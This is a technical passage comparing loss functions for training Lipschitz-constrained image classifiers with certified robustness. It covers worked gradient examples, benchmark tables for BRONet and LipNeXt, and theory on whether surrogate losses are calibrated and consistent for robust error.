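The hKR loss is named after the hinge loss and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which links 1-Lipschitz functions to the Wasserstein distance. Each extra unit of margin reduces the loss by $1 + \alpha$ when the margin is below $k$, and by 1 when it is above. A large $\alpha$ prioritizes correct classification, but the loss still has a nonzero gradient on inputs that the network classifies very confidently.

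Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels and trained the same 1-Lipschitz network with two losses. Accuracy on the training images reached 99.9% with cross-entropy ($\tau = 256$) and 99.8% with HKR ($\alpha = 256$), but certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 38% with cross-entropy and 91% with HKR. Two losses can therefore fit the same labels about equally well but produce very different margins. Neither network could predict the labels of new images, so the test does not measure useful accuracy.

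### Deciding which margins should grow

Later losses differ mainly in how they divide the available margin among inputs and rival classes. Singla and colleagues (2022) argued that cross-entropy fails to enlarge the margins of Lipschitz-constrained networks and added a reward for them, called certificate regularisation:

$$-\ln p_y - \gamma\max(0,\,m).$$

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in this loss. The reward switches on suddenly when the margin becomes positive. With two classes and $\gamma = 0.5$, the gradient doubles at that point. The paper also objects that the gradient tends to infinity as $p_y$ approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the reward's gradient with respect to the scores is a constant $\gamma$. The practical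 problem is that the cross-entropy gradient fades for easy inputs and the reward's gradient does not, so training keeps pushing to increase their margins.

That effort has a drawback because a larger margin at one input can force a smaller margin at another with a different label, as with the pair at distance $D$. Lai and colleagues support this point with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the training ramp loss, but the bound never exceeds the network's true error rate, so it places little restriction on an accurate network. Their measurements are more convincing, since no training margin in their test exceeded 2 even when they increased $\gamma$.

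Their own loss, logit annealing, reduces the weight of inputs whose margins are already large:

$$-t\,(1 - p_y)^\beta \ln p_y,$$

where $p$ is the softmax with an offset and a temperature, as before. They usually set $t = 0.75$, $o = 2$ and $\beta = 5$. An offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41 for a 1-Lipschitz network, more than three times the largest radius in their tests. With two classes, the gradient has size 1.30 at margin 0, 0.75 at margin 1 and 0.07 at margin 2, so the loss already favours small margins well before the offset is reached.

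Leino and colleagues proposed globally robust networks (GloRo). As Brau and colleagues describe it, the method adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\theta$, and applies cross-entropy to all the scores, including the new one. The abstain class has the highest score exactly when the network's prediction cannot be certified at radius $\epsilon$. If the prediction is wrong or uncertified, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$ therefore gives another upper bound on the certified error.

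EMMA, a loss introduced in 2023, gives each wrong class its own offset and recomputes the offsets for every input. According to Brau and colleagues, it therefore requires a large radius against close competitors instead of treating all wrong classes alike. Hu and colleagues, whose group introduced EMMA, later used it to train LipNeXt.

Another problem arises if $L$ can change during training. Halving every score also halves $L$ and leaves every certified radius unchanged, but it moves the offset cross-entropy closer to its value for equal scores. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) correct this in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* by calibrating the loss to both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The penalty then depends on distances in the input space, and training is less likely to make the classifier overly smooth. For a network whose $L$ is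 fixed at 1, choosing a suitable offset and temperature serves the same purpose.

### Six losses on the same scores

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives three classes the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 72/255, but a radius of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.6. The table uses $\theta = 0.6$ for the hinge and for the losses of Tsuzuku and Leino, $\gamma = 0.5$ for certificate regularisation, and the usual settings for logit annealing. A negative gradient means training raises the score. The last column shows the gradient on the correct class when its score is 2.1 instead of 0.9, which makes the margin 1.6.

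| Loss | Value | Gradient on the three scores | Right class at margin 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.75 | −0.53, 0.32, 0.21 | −0.25 |
| Certificate regularisation | 0.55 | −1.03, 0.82, 0.21 | −0.75 |
| Hinge, zero at $\theta$ | 0.20 | −1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Offset on wrong classes | 1.11 | −0.67, 0.40, 0.27 | −0.38 |
| Abstention class | 1.21 | −0.70, 0.57, 0.13 | −0.41 |
| Logit annealing | 1.40 | −1.30, 0.82, 0.48 | −0.52 |

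How a gradient is divided between classes matters more than its overall size, which the designer can compensate for by adjusting the step size. The abstention class puts 81% of the downward pressure on the runner-up, compared with 60% for the offset on all wrong classes.

The losses also differ in how they divide the gradient between inputs. When the margin grows from 0.4 to 1.6, the gradient on the correct class keeps 73% of its size under certificate regularisation but only 40% under logit annealing. Under the hinge loss it falls to zero, even though a larger margin might help the network certify similar images it has not seen.

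### Comparisons in which only the loss changes

Lai and colleagues trained the same ten-layer Lipschitz-constrained network on CIFAR-100 with three losses:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| Certificate regularisation | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |

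Certificate regularisation accounts for more than half of the total gain at the largest radius. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it did slightly better than logit annealing at that radius (11.7% against 11.6%).

The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 fits Lai and colleagues' explanation. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation raised the variance by 37%, while logit annealing raised it by 9%, so with regularisation more of the extra margin went to inputs that already had large margins.

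But the annealing factor may contribute little. Increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 7 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 only from 35.5% to 35.7%, and lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. The offset and temperature therefore probably explain much of the improvement over cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues also tuned their loss on this network and data set, which favours it in the comparison. Cross-entropy with a tuned temperature would be a stronger baseline, since temperature alone changed certified accuracy by 28 percentage points in Béthune and colleagues' experiment.

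On larger networks, the benefit of logit annealing depends on the data and the radius. Training LiResNet on ImageNet with logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, logit annealing raised the certified accuracy of the smaller version of BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues designed, from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255 but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255. When they trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with 4 million extra images from a diffusion model, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at the largest radius too, from 53.1% to 54.2%.

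### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The architecture, the size of the network and the amount of training data have larger effects than most changes of loss. These are the CIFAR-10 results for BRONet, trained with logit annealing, and LipNeXt, trained with EMMA:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
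| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points. Without them, making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the margins the network learns on the training images do not carry over to new ones.

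Among networks trained without synthetic data, an older one, AOL, still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Prach and Lampert trained it with their offset and temperature. It certifies 49.0% of images at that radius, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. This combination resembles the effect of a low $\tau$, so part of AOL's advantage may come from the loss.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reaches 52.3% and 40.7% with 86 million parameters and 2 million synthetic images, so LipNeXt leads in certified accuracy by half a percentage point. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt of the same size with a larger training radius. It certified 22.4% of images, against LiResNet's 14.2%, but its clean accuracy fell to 41.0%. The smoothed classifier of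 Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% at that radius in 2019.

### Does minimising a surrogate minimise the robust error?

A low surrogate loss can guarantee a low certified error, but the classifier with the lowest surrogate loss need not have the lowest certified error. The certified error can also exceed the robust error, which is 1 minus the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues certified 40.4% of images at 108/255 for the smaller BRONet, while a strong set of attacks left 62.6% correctly classified. The two errors could therefore differ by up to 22 percentage points.

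A surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible target error. Calibration is a simpler condition, checked one input at a time. Suppose an ambiguous input is positive with probability $\eta$ and negative otherwise. Let $s$ be the positive class's lead over the negative class, so the margin is $s$ if the label is positive and $-s$ if it is negative. If $s$ lies between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, the network can't certify a correct prediction for either label, so the expected certified error is 1. If $s$ is above $\theta$, the expected error is $1 - \eta$.

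Minimising a convex loss, such as a hinge or cross-entropy with an offset, can lead to a higher certified error than necessary. When both labels are equally likely ($\eta = 1/2$), the expected loss at score $s$ is the average of $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(-s)$, which is never less than $\ell(0)$ if $\ell$ is convex. The score $s = 0$ therefore minimises the expected value of every convex loss, but its certified error is 1, while a score large enough to be certified has an error of 1/2.

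The problem can persist when one label is clearly more likely. With $\theta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.6$, the offset cross-entropy is smallest at $s = 0.73$. That lead is too small to certify, so the error is 1 instead of the achievable 0.4. The minimizing lead exceeds $\theta$ only when the likelier label has a probability of at least about 64%.

The shifted ramp does not have this problem. With $\eta = 0.6$, its expected value is 1 at $s = 0$ and 0.4 once $s$ reaches $\theta + w$. The shift is necessary because if the ramp reached 0 at $\theta$, a lead just below $\theta$ would have almost the lowest possible loss but remain uncertified.

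*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers and gives conditions under which certain non-convex losses are. It also shows that convex losses can be calibrated if the more likely label is likely enough at every input, as in the 64% example.

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to some neural networks. It also corrects a claim in the 2020 paper by showing that a calibrated loss need not be consistent. Calibration treats each input separately, but an adversary can move one input onto another, so the best choices at neighbouring inputs may conflict. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same negative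 conclusion about convex losses without restricting the classifier to a particular family.

Later work is more favourable to the ramp loss. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) characterises the losses that are consistent for every data distribution. The ramp loss is one of them if training minimises its worst value over the perturbations and can choose any measurable function as the classifier. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense.

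A Lipschitz-constrained network can't represent every function, so the positive result for the ramp does not carry over directly. In the toy case, let the target radius be 1, so $\theta = 1$, and place a positive input at 1.1 and a negative one at −1.1. With the boundary at 0, both margins are 1.1 and the network certifies both inputs. The average shifted ramp loss with $w = 0.5$ is then 0.8. If the boundary moves to −0.4, the margins become 1.5 and 0.7, and the average loss falls to 0.5. Minimising the ramp loss therefore leaves one input uncertified, although the network could have certified both.

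Minimizing the offset cross-entropy certifies both inputs. The two margins can add up to at most 2.2, and because this loss is strictly convex, it is smallest when both are 1.1. A ramp loss of width 0.1 would also allow both certificates, but its gradient would be nonzero only for margins between 1 and 1.1, so gradient descent might never find them.
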